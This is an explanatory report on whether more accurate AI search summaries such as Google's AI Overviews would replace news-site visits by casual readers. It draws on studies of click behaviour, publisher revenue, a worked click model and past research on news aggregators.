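# Would more accurate AI search summaries replace news websites for casual readers?

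## What the claim says and how AI search summaries work

An AI search summary is an answer that a language model writes from web pages retrieved moments earlier. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely words. Search engines and chatbots both show these summaries. Google launched its version, the AI Overview, in 2024 and usually puts it above the ordinary links. TechSpot reported that the feature had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026.

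Some of the pages behind these answers belong to news publishers, who fear that a reader with the answer will skip the article. Karadeglija (2025) reported several versions of this fear for The Canadian Press in August 2025, in *Canadian news publishers, experts raise alarm over Google search AI summaries*. Alfred Hermida, a journalism professor at the University of British Columbia, said people used to search for something, see a link to a news story that sounded interesting, and click. Now they can read a summary instead, which he said "may be enough" because most people are casual news consumers.

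Hermida did not say that a summary must be accurate to be "enough". In the same article, Clifton van der Linden of McMaster University observed that users can find a summary useful even when it is wrong. The claim that more accurate summaries would replace news sites also assumes that people still click through to articles because they doubt the summaries. Hermida could be right even if this assumption is wrong, because readers may already settle for summaries they have no reason to trust.

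### What would count as replacement

In this report, a casual reader is someone who follows the news briefly or by chance, without a subscription or a regular habit of visiting news sites. The same person can read every word about one football club and only glance at politics, so it makes most sense to apply the label to a person's reading of a subject rather than to the person.

A news visit means opening a news story on a publisher's own site, not just seeing its headline in search results. Visits to a newspaper site's recipes or television listings do not count, because losing them costs the publisher money but does not show how people follow the news. Someone who types in a newspaper's address or taps a link from a friend does not see a search summary on the way, so summaries can affect those visits only by changing the habit of visiting that way.

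Economists call one product a substitute for another when using the first reduces use of the second, and a complement when it increases that use. In a made-up example, casual readers run 1,000 searches about a flood. Without a summary on the page, 300 lead to a news site and the rest end on the results page. With a summary, 180 lead to a news site. The summary has displaced 120 visits, 40% of the original number. It caused only 120 of the 820 zero-click searches (searches that end without a visit to any outside website), since the other 700 would have ended that way anyway.

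Even the 40% figure could be misleading. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that people who use AI Overviews search more. If the same readers ran about 1,670 searches where they once ran 1,000, an 18% click rate would bring the news sites back to 300 visits. The relevant measure is therefore the number of visits per reader over some period, which is V₀ without summaries and V(a) with summaries of accuracy a. Summaries are substitutes if V(a) < V₀ and complements if V(a) > V₀. The claim about accuracy is stronger than either inequality because it requires V(a) to fall as accuracy rises and to end up close to zero.

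V₀ is hard to measure because nobody can observe the visits a reader would have made without the summary. Google has begun to give site owners click counts and click-through rates (the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click) for its AI features. Wilson-Beales (2026) points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that these reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced. Measuring that requires a comparison with similar people, or similar searches, without the summary.

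### From the question to the answer

A language model alone answers from what it learned in training, which becomes outdated and can't be traced to a source. In *Explaining grounding*, Rijo (2026) traces the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors, who connected a model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The system first retrieves relevant text, then writes the answer from it. AI Overviews work the same way, using Google's web index instead of Wikipedia.

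If someone in the invented town of Eastmere asks Google when the local swimming pool will close, Google's systems have to decide whether to show a summary. Google says that a summary should add something to the ordinary results and that confidence in its quality should be high. The company tries to keep summaries off highly sensitive subjects and searches for which the web holds little good material, and it warns that they may not appear on breaking stories. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, note that Google does not publish the criteria or thresholds, so outsiders can learn the rule only by running searches and counting how often summaries appear. Google's systems probably can't make the decision entirely before they look for pages, because confidence in an answer must depend partly on which pages turn up.

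Retrieval starts with an ordinary search. According to a Google document reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the systems check that the ranked results fit the query and pass snippets from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In the pool example, these might cover the council's vote and the state of the building. Fan-out may help explain why Xu and colleagues found many cited sites missing from the first page of ordinary results.

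Publishers have some control over whether their pages enter this process. A page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet. Under Google's current guide for site owners, the site must also be included in the AI features through a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for publishers. In the United Kingdom, the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has made such control a legal duty. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to let publishers withhold their content from AI answers, and forbids Google from lowering their ordinary search rankings for doing so.

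A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the answer from the retrieved material, and the system attaches links to pages that support it. Rijo reports that outside developers receive each citation with the page's address and title, plus the start and end positions of the passage the page is supposed to support. Readers of an AI Overview see less precise citations, such as a small link icon, a group of source cards or a scrollable row of links. Google weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources when choosing which links to display, so the visible links may not include every source used in the answer.

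Finally, Google places the Overview above the ordinary results, sometimes with advertisements above it. If the Overview is long, readers have to click "Show more" to see the rest.

Different errors arise at different steps in this process. The examples below about the Oscars, the Artemis II mission and the Coachella festival come from Xu and colleagues, who broke thousands of AI Overviews into single claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pizza advice appeared in an early AI Overview and made headlines. The other examples are invented.

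| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to show | A summary appears while the facts are still moving | A death toll in the first hour after an earthquake |
| Retrieval | A bad source | A joke about gluing toppings to a pizza, repeated as advice |
| Retrieval | An outdated page | A finishing time for the 2026 Oscars that matches a page about the 2025 ceremony |
| Generation | A misread source | Artemis II "orbits the Moon", from pages describing a loop around it without entering orbit |
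| Generation | An omission | News of an arrest, without the suspect's release the next day |
| Citation | A link that does not support the claim | Coachella tickets on sale through AXS, a seller that no cited page mentions |
| Placement | A qualification drops out of sight | "Police have not confirmed this", hidden behind "Show more" |

"Omission" has two meanings in this field. In the table, it means that the summary leaves out something a reader needed. Xu and colleagues call a claim "omitted" when none of the cited pages addresses it, as with the Coachella tickets, which is closer to a citation failure. Their method starts from the claims a summary makes, so it cannot detect missing facts that a reader needed.

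Better models would probably help most with misreadings and omissions, and less with pages that were already wrong when published. Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, told The Canadian Press that nothing is checked between retrieval and generation, and called this a fundamental problem that more computing power and data would not solve. Google's November 2026 document, however, describes checks before a response appears. Both accounts can be true, because a check on the finished answer can confirm that it matches its sources without confirming that the sources are right.

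### Summaries that arrive unasked

People do not have to opt in to see Google's AI Overviews. Google says in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that users cannot turn the feature off, but they can select a "Web" filter after a search to see only text links. Xu and colleagues suspect that many people do not realise the summaries are written by AI.

AI Mode, Google's conversational search, replaces the usual results page with a generated answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. People generally reach it by selecting it. Google introduced it in March 2025 as an experiment for volunteers, and by June 2026 it had passed a billion monthly users. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may run on different models and show different links for the same question. Using a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a more deliberate choice still,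 because the user has to open a separate service.

The distinction affects what studies of these tools can show about casual readers. People who ask a chatbot about the news have chosen that kind of answer, and they may already have been light users of news sites. Overviews also reach people who didn't choose them, so a change in those people's clicking is easier to attribute to the summary. The distinction is becoming less clear, however, because phone users can now expand an Overview, type a follow-up question and land in AI Mode.

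### Accuracy, grounding and perceived accuracy

In the Eastmere pool example, the local paper reports on Monday that the pool will close on 31 March. On Thursday the council votes to keep it open until 30 September, and the paper publishes a second story. On Friday someone searches for the closing date.

If the summary gives 31 March and links to Monday's story, it is grounded, because the cited page supports it, but inaccurate, because the date has changed. If it gives 30 September but still links to Monday's story, it is accurate but ungrounded. It is both accurate and grounded only if it gives 30 September and links to Thursday's story. Perceived accuracy is how reliable the reader believes the answer to be. It could easily be the same in all three cases, since the reader sees a confidently worded sentence with the local paper's name beside it. A reader who remembers the pizza glue answer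 may also distrust a summary that is both accurate and grounded.

Definitions of grounding also vary in strictness. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for a tool that scores text against reference documents, defines a claim as grounded only if the documents entail all of it. "The pool will close on 30 September because of repair costs" would not count as grounded if Thursday's story gave the date but no reason. Xu and colleagues also accept claims that the sources support only in broader terms, including the one about the Oscars' finishing time. Error rates from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

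When deciding whether to click, readers can rely only on how accurate they think a summary is. More accurate summaries can therefore change visits to news sites only to the extent that people notice the improvement, through their own experience or the product's reputation. People can also trust summaries more than their quality justifies. Shah worried that the systems will become good enough for people to trust them beyond their abilities.

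An accurate, well-grounded summary may still leave out most of the article. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* tested this with four AI models on 140 Canadian articles, with web search switched on. Every model produced answers that the auditors judged to cover enough of the reporting that many consumers would rarely need the source. This finding concerns the text of the answers and doesn't show what readers did next.

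### What a visit earns

Publishers earn money from casual readers mainly through advertising. Advertisements load when a reader opens a page, and advertisers typically pay a set price per thousand showings. At an invented price of $5 per thousand, a page with three advertisements earns 1.5 cents per visit, so the 120 visits lost in the flood example would have earned $1.80. These sums are small, but publishers depend on their total across many visits. Xu and colleagues detected display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite, while Google's own advertisements continued to run on results pages with an Overview.

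A visit is also a chance to sell a subscription. If one visit in 2,000 led to a $100 subscription, that chance would be worth 5 cents, more than three times the advertising. How much subscription income a summary takes away depends on which visits are lost. Google maintains that people who click through from a page with an Overview tend to spend longer on the site, and if the lost visits were mostly idle ones, subscriptions would fall less than traffic. Paul Deegan, who heads the trade group News Media Canada, said, "Zero clicks is zero revenue for the publisher." That is right about advertising but a little too strong for publishers' income as a whole, since Google has begun paying for news in Canada under the Online News Act of 2023.

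### Four competing views

Some observers expect more accurate summaries to replace news sites. They think people still open the article because they cannot rely on the summary, and that once they can, the 180 remaining visits in the flood example will fall to almost none. Others think casual readers will stop visiting whether or not the errors are fixed, because summaries are convenient and these readers seldom check them. A third group expects news sites to keep their casual readers, because many of them want something other than a quick answer or reach the sites without searching. Still others think replacement will undermine the summaries themselves, because if summaries take away the visits that pay for reporting, there will be fewer reporters to write stories like Thursday's about the pool.

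## The case that a good enough summary replaces the visit

Better accuracy and convenience are separate reasons to expect summaries to replace news sites. People sometimes confuse the two because newspapers lose visits either way, but they lead to different predictions about how improved accuracy would affect visits.

### The error argument

According to the error argument, readers still visit news sites because summaries make mistakes, so they would have no reason to click if summaries were rarely wrong. Technology executives have come closest to stating this. In January 2024 Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, wrote that its users get "instant, reliable answers to any question", with sources cited, and don't need to click on links. Contrary Research quotes his post in its profile of Perplexity.

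Srinivas talked about reliability, but Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites, talks about trust. According to *Publishers facing existential threat from AI, Cloudflare CEO says*, he said in June 2025 that people had come to trust AI more over the previous six months, "which means they're not reading original content". He made the same connection a year later in Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026), adding that people do not click on the footnotes.

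Prince supports his case by comparing the number of pages each company's software fetches from publishers with the number of visitors it sends them. By his 2025 figures, Google fetched 18 pages for every visitor it sent, up from two ten years earlier. OpenAI fetched 1,500 and Anthropic 60,000. These ratios are weak evidence about trust, because they can rise when the software fetches more pages, for instance to train a model, even if readers click as often as before. Prince also had a commercial interest, since Cloudflare was releasing a tool to stop AI companies from copying sites.

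Some publishers think their reputations can have the same effect as better accuracy. According to *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), from Britain's Association of Online Publishers, people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking when they trust its source. A familiar newspaper's name can therefore make a summary seem more accurate without any change to its text.

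The error argument needs three premises:

1. A casual reader who has seen a summary opens the article mainly because the summary might be wrong.
2. Readers notice when summaries become more accurate.
3. The article offers little else that is worth the trip.

If all three premises hold, visits fall towards zero as accuracy rises. Srinivas and Prince both skip the second premise because they treat reliability and trust as going together. The first premise is doubtful too, because a reader who distrusts a summary can move on without clicking. In *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports from the association's survey that about a third of users feel no need to click when they completely distrust the source, the same proportion as when they completely trust it.

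### The convenience argument

According to the convenience argument, casual readers already stop at the summary because an error in it would matter little to them. Hermida said a summary "may be enough" for these readers. Clifton van der Linden, explaining to Karadeglija why search traffic was changing so quickly, said a summary can be useful without being correct.

A wrong answer can still be useful to a reader. It can settle an argument in a pub, for example, and nobody there may ever learn that it was wrong. If people don't click through to news sites because the summaries are useful, correcting the errors would leave traffic roughly unchanged. Van der Linden said only that usefulness was part of the reason, and he noted that many summaries are accurate.

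In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), Northwestern University researcher Nick Hagar says of the people in a study of AI and news, "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect." They accept the flaws because asking a quick question and getting a condensed reply is so convenient for most of what they do. All twenty people in the study preferred AI to going directly to a publisher, though this is less striking if they had already chosen to use these tools.

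Other journalism scholars and practitioners have made similar arguments:

- Marie Gilot, whom Online Journalism Blog's *No, the explainer isn’t dead. It just needs a reason to live* (2025) quotes, wrote that readers like AI answers "well enough" and do not click on article links. Her list of what publishers are losing to AI runs from explainers and aggregated news to recipes and the opening hours of government offices.
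- Park and Thomson, in *In the era of AI-generated news, readers value trust over customised content*, observe that people do not always have a need, or the time, to click through to the original.
- Couraceiro and Pais (2026), in *News sufficiency*, give the idea a name. News sufficiency is the state in which summarised content "feels enough" for a person's immediate needs and so weakens the incentive to open the article.

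Couraceiro and Pais based their concept on the text of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search to 72 queries that eight people entered in European Portuguese. The chatbots produced coherent headlines that could satisfy curiosity, but they often gave outdated or irrelevant information when the query was just a keyword. An answer can apparently look sufficient without being current. The study's subtitle refers to summaries reducing news consumption, but the study did not measure whether anyone went on to open an article.

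Publishers give similar accounts. When the actress Sorcha Cusack left the television drama *Father Brown* in January 2025, newspapers belonging to Reach, among them the Mirror and the Express, covered her departure and drew fewer readers than they would have expected a year earlier. According to the BBC's *Publishers fear AI summaries are hitting online traffic*, Reach attributed this to readers being happy with AI Overviews. The example fits the convenience argument because a viewer who gets a detail of the departure wrong loses almost nothing. It is weaker as evidence because Reach compared the story's readership with its own expectations, not with similar readers who saw no summary.

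The premises of the convenience argument are:

1. A casual reader wants a quick answer and loses little if it is wrong.
2. Today's summaries already look sound enough for that purpose.
3. The article offers little else that is worth the trip.

If these premises hold, casual readers have already stopped clicking, and further gains in accuracy change little. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) gives some support to the first premise. In more than 24,000 conversations from a site where people compare AI search systems, the quality of the cited news sources had no significant effect on users' satisfaction. But the systems rarely cited sources of low credibility, so users had few to object to.

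### Where the arguments part

Both arguments depend on the premise that the article offers little beyond the answer, but they differ on why a reader who has seen a summary would still click. Suppose Google halved the errors in its summaries and everyone knew it. Visits to news sites would drop if the error argument is right, but would hardly change if the convenience argument is right, because few readers cared about errors to begin with. Likewise, a well-publicised run of errors should send readers back to news sites if the error argument is right, but not if they use summaries for convenience.

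A low click rate would follow from either argument, so it can't settle the matter alone. Publishers' plans don't show which argument publishers believe, either. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine company Condé Nast, said in an interview that the company now plans "as if search is zero", according to Search Engine Land's *Condé Nast expects search to become a single-digit of its traffic*. He does not expect Google traffic to vanish completely, and he blames years of changes to Google's rankings as well as AI Overviews.

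Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 digital leaders in 51 countries and territories. On average, they expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. Many thought chatbots would turn general news into a commodity that readers can get anywhere in much the same form. Most therefore foresee a heavy loss of search traffic, but one well short of replacement.

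*Answer Engines Are the Wrong Shape for News*, from the newsletter Attention Markets, argues that the economics would be hard for publishers "even if AI answers were perfect", because a finished answer makes the sources look optional. This partly supports the convenience argument, because a polished answer discourages clicks whether or not it is accurate. The newsletter also accepts that a short answer may be all a person needs for the weather or a game score.

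### A model of the click

None of these people puts the argument in mathematical form. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it makes the disagreement exact. A reader who has seen a summary clicks through to the news site if

v + (s − a)L > c

where

- v is the extra value of the page, meaning whatever the article offers beyond the answer, such as detail, photographs or good writing;
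- s is the perceived accuracy of the site, from 0 to 1;
- a is the perceived accuracy of the summary, on the same scale;
- L is the loss the reader would suffer from believing a wrong answer;
- c is the cost of the visit, including the wait, the advertisements and any demand to subscribe.

A reader who relies on the summary expects to lose (1 − a)L through error, and one who relies on the site expects to lose (1 − s)L. The middle term, (s − a)L, is the difference between these losses, and so the value of checking. Rearranging the inequality shows that the summary suffices once a reaches s − (c − v)/L.

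The swimming pool in Eastmere gives an example with v = 1, c = 5 and s = 0.97. A parent is about to pay for a term of lessons and would lose 50 if the closing date were wrong. The parent's threshold is 0.97 − 4/50, or 0.89. At a perceived accuracy of 0.85, the visit is worth 1 + 0.12 × 50 = 7, which is more than c, so the parent clicks. At 0.91, it is worth only 4, so the parent stays on the results page, as the error argument predicts.

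A neighbour who hasn't swum for years asks the same question out of curiosity and would lose only 10 from a wrong answer. The neighbour's accuracy threshold for relying on the summary is 0.97 − 4/10, or 0.57. Summaries exceeded that long ago, so on the convenience argument, the rise from 0.85 to 0.91 doesn't change the neighbour's choice.

The 0.91 here is the reader's belief, though it happens to match a measured figure. Fast Company Middle East's *Publishers can’t control AI answers. They can’t ignore them either* reports that AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time in a test the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times in spring 2026.

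Both arguments can be true of different searches. In the flood example, 180 of 1,000 searches still led to a news site after a summary appeared. Suppose the stakes were low in 820 of the 1,000 searches, moderate in 120 and high in 60, with v, c and s as before.

| Loss from being wrong (L) | Searches | Summary suffices at a = | Visits at a = 0.85 | Visits at a = 0.91 | Visits at a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
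| 10 | 820 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 120 | 0.89 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.95 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 180 | 60 | 0 |

The convenience argument holds for most of these searches, since 820 of them produce no visit at any level of accuracy in the table, and the error argument holds for the visits that remain. The rise from 0.85 to 0.91 affects only 12% of the searches but removes two-thirds of the remaining visits. At 0.95 no visits remain, even though readers still think the site is slightly more reliable. A summary can therefore replace the visit without matching the news site, as long as the difference is too small to justify a visit.

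Some evidence suggests that stakes matter to real readers. The people in Hagar's study still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories, and the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that many people check AI answers on health and politics against traditional sources.

In the model, a site can also lose readers when the summary gets no more accurate. With a at 0.85, the parent's visit is worth 7, so a site would lose the parent if another advertisement and a subscription notice raised the inconvenience of visiting from 5 to 7. The people in Hagar's study named advertisements and paywalls among their reasons for preferring AI. The neighbour's visit is worth 2.2 at the same value of a, so a site that cut the inconvenience to 2 would win that visit back.

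The replacement case fails when v exceeds c, meaning that the reader values the article itself more than avoiding the trip. As long as the reader thinks the site is at least as reliable as the summary, a more accurate summary won't end the visit. With v = 6 and c = 5, the reader clicks even when a equals s. Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism at Birmingham City University, similarly argues in his reply to Gilot that readers who enjoy the wit or rigour of a newspaper's explainers may keep coming back for them.

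Not every reader meets the condition that the news site seems more reliable than the summary. People in Hagar's study described AI platforms as less biased than publishers. If a reader puts the site's reliability at 0.85 and the summary's at 0.95, checking the site has a negative value, and higher stakes make the visit less worthwhile. With v = 6 and L = 50, the visit is worth 6 + 50 × (0.85 − 0.95) = 1, well below its cost.

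### When trust runs ahead of accuracy

Chirag Shah told Karadeglija that better technology could make the problem of errors worse. He fears that people will come to trust these systems more than their abilities warrant, which in the model means that *a* rises above the summary's true accuracy.

Shah's earlier article, *AI search answers are fast food of your information diet*, suggests how that could happen. Shah points out that a reasonable person can tell that advice to put glue on a pizza is wrong, whereas a mistake about an ordinary fact is hard to detect. One of his examples is an AI Overview stating that no African country's name begins with K. Kenya's does, but a student doing homework might well copy the answer down. Companies have good reason to fix the ridiculous errors first, but readers also learn to be careful from those errors.

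Suppose summaries get 15 answers in 100 wrong, and eight of the 15 are absurd. A reader who notices only the absurd ones puts the summaries' accuracy at 0.92. The company then fixes those eight. True accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.93, but the reader now sees no errors and believes the summaries are practically always right. If L is 200 and the other numbers stay as before, this reader stops clicking. That is a mistake, even though the summaries have improved, because a visit would be worth 1 + (0.97 − 0.93) × 200 = 9, more than the 5 needed to justify it.

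Shah's worry is a problem for the error argument's simple link between accuracy and trust, but it makes the loss of visits more likely. News sites could lose even the readers who care about accuracy, well before the summaries are reliable enough to justify their trust.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats s and a as separate beliefs, although readers can trust a summary more because they trust the newspaper it cites. People in Hagar's study scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without opening them, and some reasoned that they could trust the AI's answer because they trusted CNN. This may explain why complete trust and complete distrust both discourage clicking in Reeves's survey. A reader who distrusts the source sees little to gain from visiting it, and one who trusts it fully already trusts the summary too. In both cases the difference between s and a is small.

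Readers can also ask the AI another question, an option the model does not include. Reeves found that some people stopped because the first answer was sufficient, while others stayed to ask follow-up questions. Someone who doubts a summary can ask for more detail and feel reassured without consulting anything else. Checking this way raises perceived accuracy, even if the second answer is no better than the first.

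A larger omission is habit. The model treats readers as weighing every visit afresh, but people who search many times a day mostly do what they did last time. Stuart Forrest, who oversees search strategy at the magazine publisher Bauer Media, told the BBC that he had seen no drop in traffic from AI Overviews but expected trouble "as consumers get used to these panels". Reeves reports that about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. He takes this as evidence that regular use makes people stop there, but it could equally be that people who like to stop there become regular users.

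If Reeves is right about habit, visits lost as summaries become more accurate may not return if accuracy later falls, because readers who have stopped checking will not notice that the summaries have got worse.

The model also assumes that the reader starts with a question, but much casual news reading doesn't begin that way. Someone looks up a bus timetable, notices a headline about a strike and reads the article. They couldn't have valued it beforehand because they didn't know it existed. Shah argues that a list of results leaves room for discovery and serendipity, which a single answer removes. On this view, summaries make news sites lose some visits that had nothing to do with checking facts. The opposite could also happen. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a 2026 journal article, suggests that chatbots and AI search could significantly lower the barriers to following the news,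 and might disrupt news habits as aggregators and social media did.

Finally, the model covers only searches that already show a summary, and accuracy may also affect how many do. The Reuters Institute noted in January 2026 that Google had largely kept AI Overviews off searches about hard news, perhaps because the summaries contained invented facts. If better accuracy led Google to show more of them, visits could fall even if no reader cared about accuracy. At the click rates in the flood example, 30% without a summary and 18% with one, news sites would get 288 visits from 1,000 searches if summaries appeared on 100 of them, and 228 if summaries appeared on 600.

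## The case that news sites would keep their casual readers

Google's executives say that readers who get an answer become curious and click through, rather than stopping there as the replacement case assumes. Economists found something similar when they studied news aggregators, which publishers once expected to take their readers. News sites also offer things that an answer doesn't.

### Google's argument

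Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that clicks from Google's unpaid results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She wrote that Google was also sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits that don't end with the user quickly going back.

Reid's explanation is that AI Overviews lead people to search more often and ask longer, more complex questions, while the results page shows them more links. A summary can also give people a new reason to click. Suppose someone searches for news about a flood and learns from the summary that the town took down its flood barrier two years ago. They may then click a link to find out who made that decision. If this happens often enough, summaries will increase visits to news sites.

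Reid accepted that people who want a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, may stop at the answer. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said in April 2026 that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves. Those visits may be worth little to a publisher's subscription department, but they are typical of casual reading. A person who opens a story about the Eastmere pool, finds the closing date and leaves after eight seconds has still made a news visit. Reid therefore nearly agrees with Hermida about these readers.

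Her figures are also hard to apply to news. Reid counted clicks to all websites, and she said traffic was moving towards sites with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. News sites could lose a large share of their visits while the total stayed the same. The comparison with a year earlier is a weak test too, because Google had already introduced AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024.

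Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, a blogger's reply to Reid, complains that she did not explain what "relatively stable" means. If people search more while total clicks stay the same, each search yields fewer clicks, and publishers' traffic depends on continued growth in searches. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from randomly chosen users and found that the Overviews changed neither how often people searched nor the quality of their clicks.

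Google's more recent, larger figures don't settle the matter. In July 2026 Nick Fox, the executive responsible for Search, wrote that its AI features alone send "billions of clicks" to websites every week. According to PPC Land, search marketers objected that the figure means little without the number of searches that produced it. Fox also did not say how many of those clicks would have happened without the AI features.

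In December 2026 Google added that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales found that this was not true for most of the sites he checked, though he warns that they are not a fair sample of the web. All of these sites appeared more often in Google's AI features in the later of the two periods he compared, but click-through rates fell for most of them.

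Southern (2026) describes a more direct test in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. The site opted out of the AI features and estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks, which suggests that links in AI answers can matter a good deal to a site. But its ordinary listings may have gained clicks after it opted out, so some of those visitors may have come anyway. Opting out also removes only the site's links, not the summaries themselves, so this test can't show how many people would have visited if Google had never introduced the summaries.

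Google has tried to make the links more attractive. Since May 2026 users have been able to choose preferred sources, whose links carry a badge in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google found that the badge roughly doubles click-through rates, according to PPC Land. The badge probably has little effect on casual readers, who are unlikely to have chosen a preferred newspaper. People who did choose one may already have been more likely to click on its links.

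Better support for Reid's argument comes from outside the news business. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite a study of the discussion site Reddit, where more people commented, and commented more, after exposure to AI Overviews. They suggest Reddit may benefit because the Overviews often link to it, although it doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results. A small news site that usually ranks low in ordinary search could gain in the same way if the summaries cited it often.

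### What happened with news aggregators

News aggregators such as Google News collect headlines and short extracts from many publishers and link to the full articles. Publishers feared them for much the same reason they now fear AI Overviews. Rupert Murdoch called the aggregators "parasites", as Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues recall in *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments*.

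An aggregator reduces visits to publishers' sites when people read only the extracts, but increases them when people discover articles they would never have looked for. Several disputes between Google and the news industry allowed economists to measure which effect was larger.

In December 2009 Google stopped adding articles from the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to Google News for about seven weeks while the two negotiated a new contract. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compared the sites people visited immediately after Google News with those they visited after Yahoo! News, which kept its AP articles throughout. The odds that a Google News user went on to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28% relative to Yahoo! News users. After Google fully restored the articles, the odds rose by 96%.

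This case resembles AI summaries more closely than most aggregator research does, because Google News displayed AP stories at length on its own pages. Chiou and Tucker give the example of an AP report on Michigan's economy, which people could read on Google News before looking for more in the *Detroit News*. The effect was mainly on local news sites and those with a national reputation for quality. But the data cover only the next site people visited, so they cannot show whether people read more news over a week.

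A broader test came in Spain on 16 December 2014, when Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in response to a new law requiring aggregators to pay publishers for links and extracts. If the service had been taking readers from publishers, visits to Spanish news sites should have risen.

Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found the opposite in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*. Daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by between 8% and 14%, relative to sites in countries where Google News continued as before. In their VoxEU column, *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, they write that the losses were largest at regional, sports and low-ranked sites, which they describe as having a larger share of casual readers. National newspapers lost little, and business newspapers had no detectable loss. This is the most direct evidence from Spain that an intermediary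 can bring casual readers to news sites, although they inferred who was casual from the type of site rather than by following individual readers.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, did have records of individual browsing. But people who use Google News may simply like news more than other people, so the researchers paired each Google News user with a non-user who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the shutdown, when neither had the service. If the two had the same tastes, any difference in their reading before the shutdown was due to Google News.

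Before the shutdown, the 2,317 Google News users had read about 20% more news than their partners, counting the Google News front page itself. They had viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' own sites. The effect differed between large and small publishers:

| Effect of Google News on page views | 20 largest publishers | Smaller publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | +20% | +45% |
| Home pages and other pages that list stories | −14% | No significant change |
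| All pages | No significant change | +26% |

For the large publishers, extra article views made up for fewer visits to the home page. They may still have lost money, because newspapers earned much more from advertising on home pages than on articles.

These results are less informative about people who hardly read any news. The main analysis left out pairs with fewer than 100 news page views after the shutdown, and the typical person who remained had nearly 300. But Athey and colleagues report that the pattern was the same when they included everyone.

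Small publishers don't always benefit from aggregators, though. In *Competing for attention on digital platforms*, Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied German local news sites that several aggregators removed during a legal dispute. After removal, a site larger than three-quarters of the others lost about 4% of its monthly visits, while one smaller than three-quarters gained about 17%.

The Spanish and German results are compatible. Google News shut down in Spain, so small sites lost a way to reach readers. In Germany, the aggregators carried on without the removed sites, which no longer had to compete with better-known newspapers on the same page. Meyer and colleagues argue that well-known newspapers attract most of the attention on aggregator pages. The list of sources beside an AI answer could favour them in the same way.

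### Where the comparison with aggregators fails

People who see a story on an aggregator usually have to go elsewhere to read it, whereas an AI summary can contain everything they wanted to know. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn against applying the aggregator results to AI Overviews for this reason. They found that after AI Overviews launched in the United States, search traffic to English Wikipedia articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions of the same articles. Wikipedia may be especially easy to replace because it consists largely of short factual explanations.

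In 2012, Dellarocas and colleagues tested how the length of a news extract affects whether people click through to the full article. They used Newscron, a Swiss news app that showed iPhone users the opening of an article and a button to read the rest on the newspaper's site, and they varied the length of the extract at random. People clicked through 72% of the time when the extract was 98 characters long, and 55% of the time when it was 343 characters, or roughly 50 words. Both rates are far higher than those on a search page, partly because these people had already tapped on the story.

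An aggregator can therefore increase visits to news sites overall, as Google News did in Spain, even if showing more text makes the increase smaller. But even with the longest extract, more than half of readers still wanted the article. One reason may be that Newscron cut the article off after a set number of characters, so readers had to click to see how the last sentence ended. A finished summary doesn't give them that reason to click, so AI summaries probably discourage more clicks than extracts of the same length.

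The experiment also helps explain why publishers let aggregators show their work. When several articles about the same story competed, people were more likely to choose one with a longer extract. A newspaper can therefore win readers from its rivals by letting an aggregator show more, even if newspapers as a group receive fewer visits. The German publisher Axel Springer may have lost readers to its rivals in this way in October 2014. It refused to let Google News use its extracts for free, so Google showed shorter ones, and visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by 8%. The company gave in after about two weeks.

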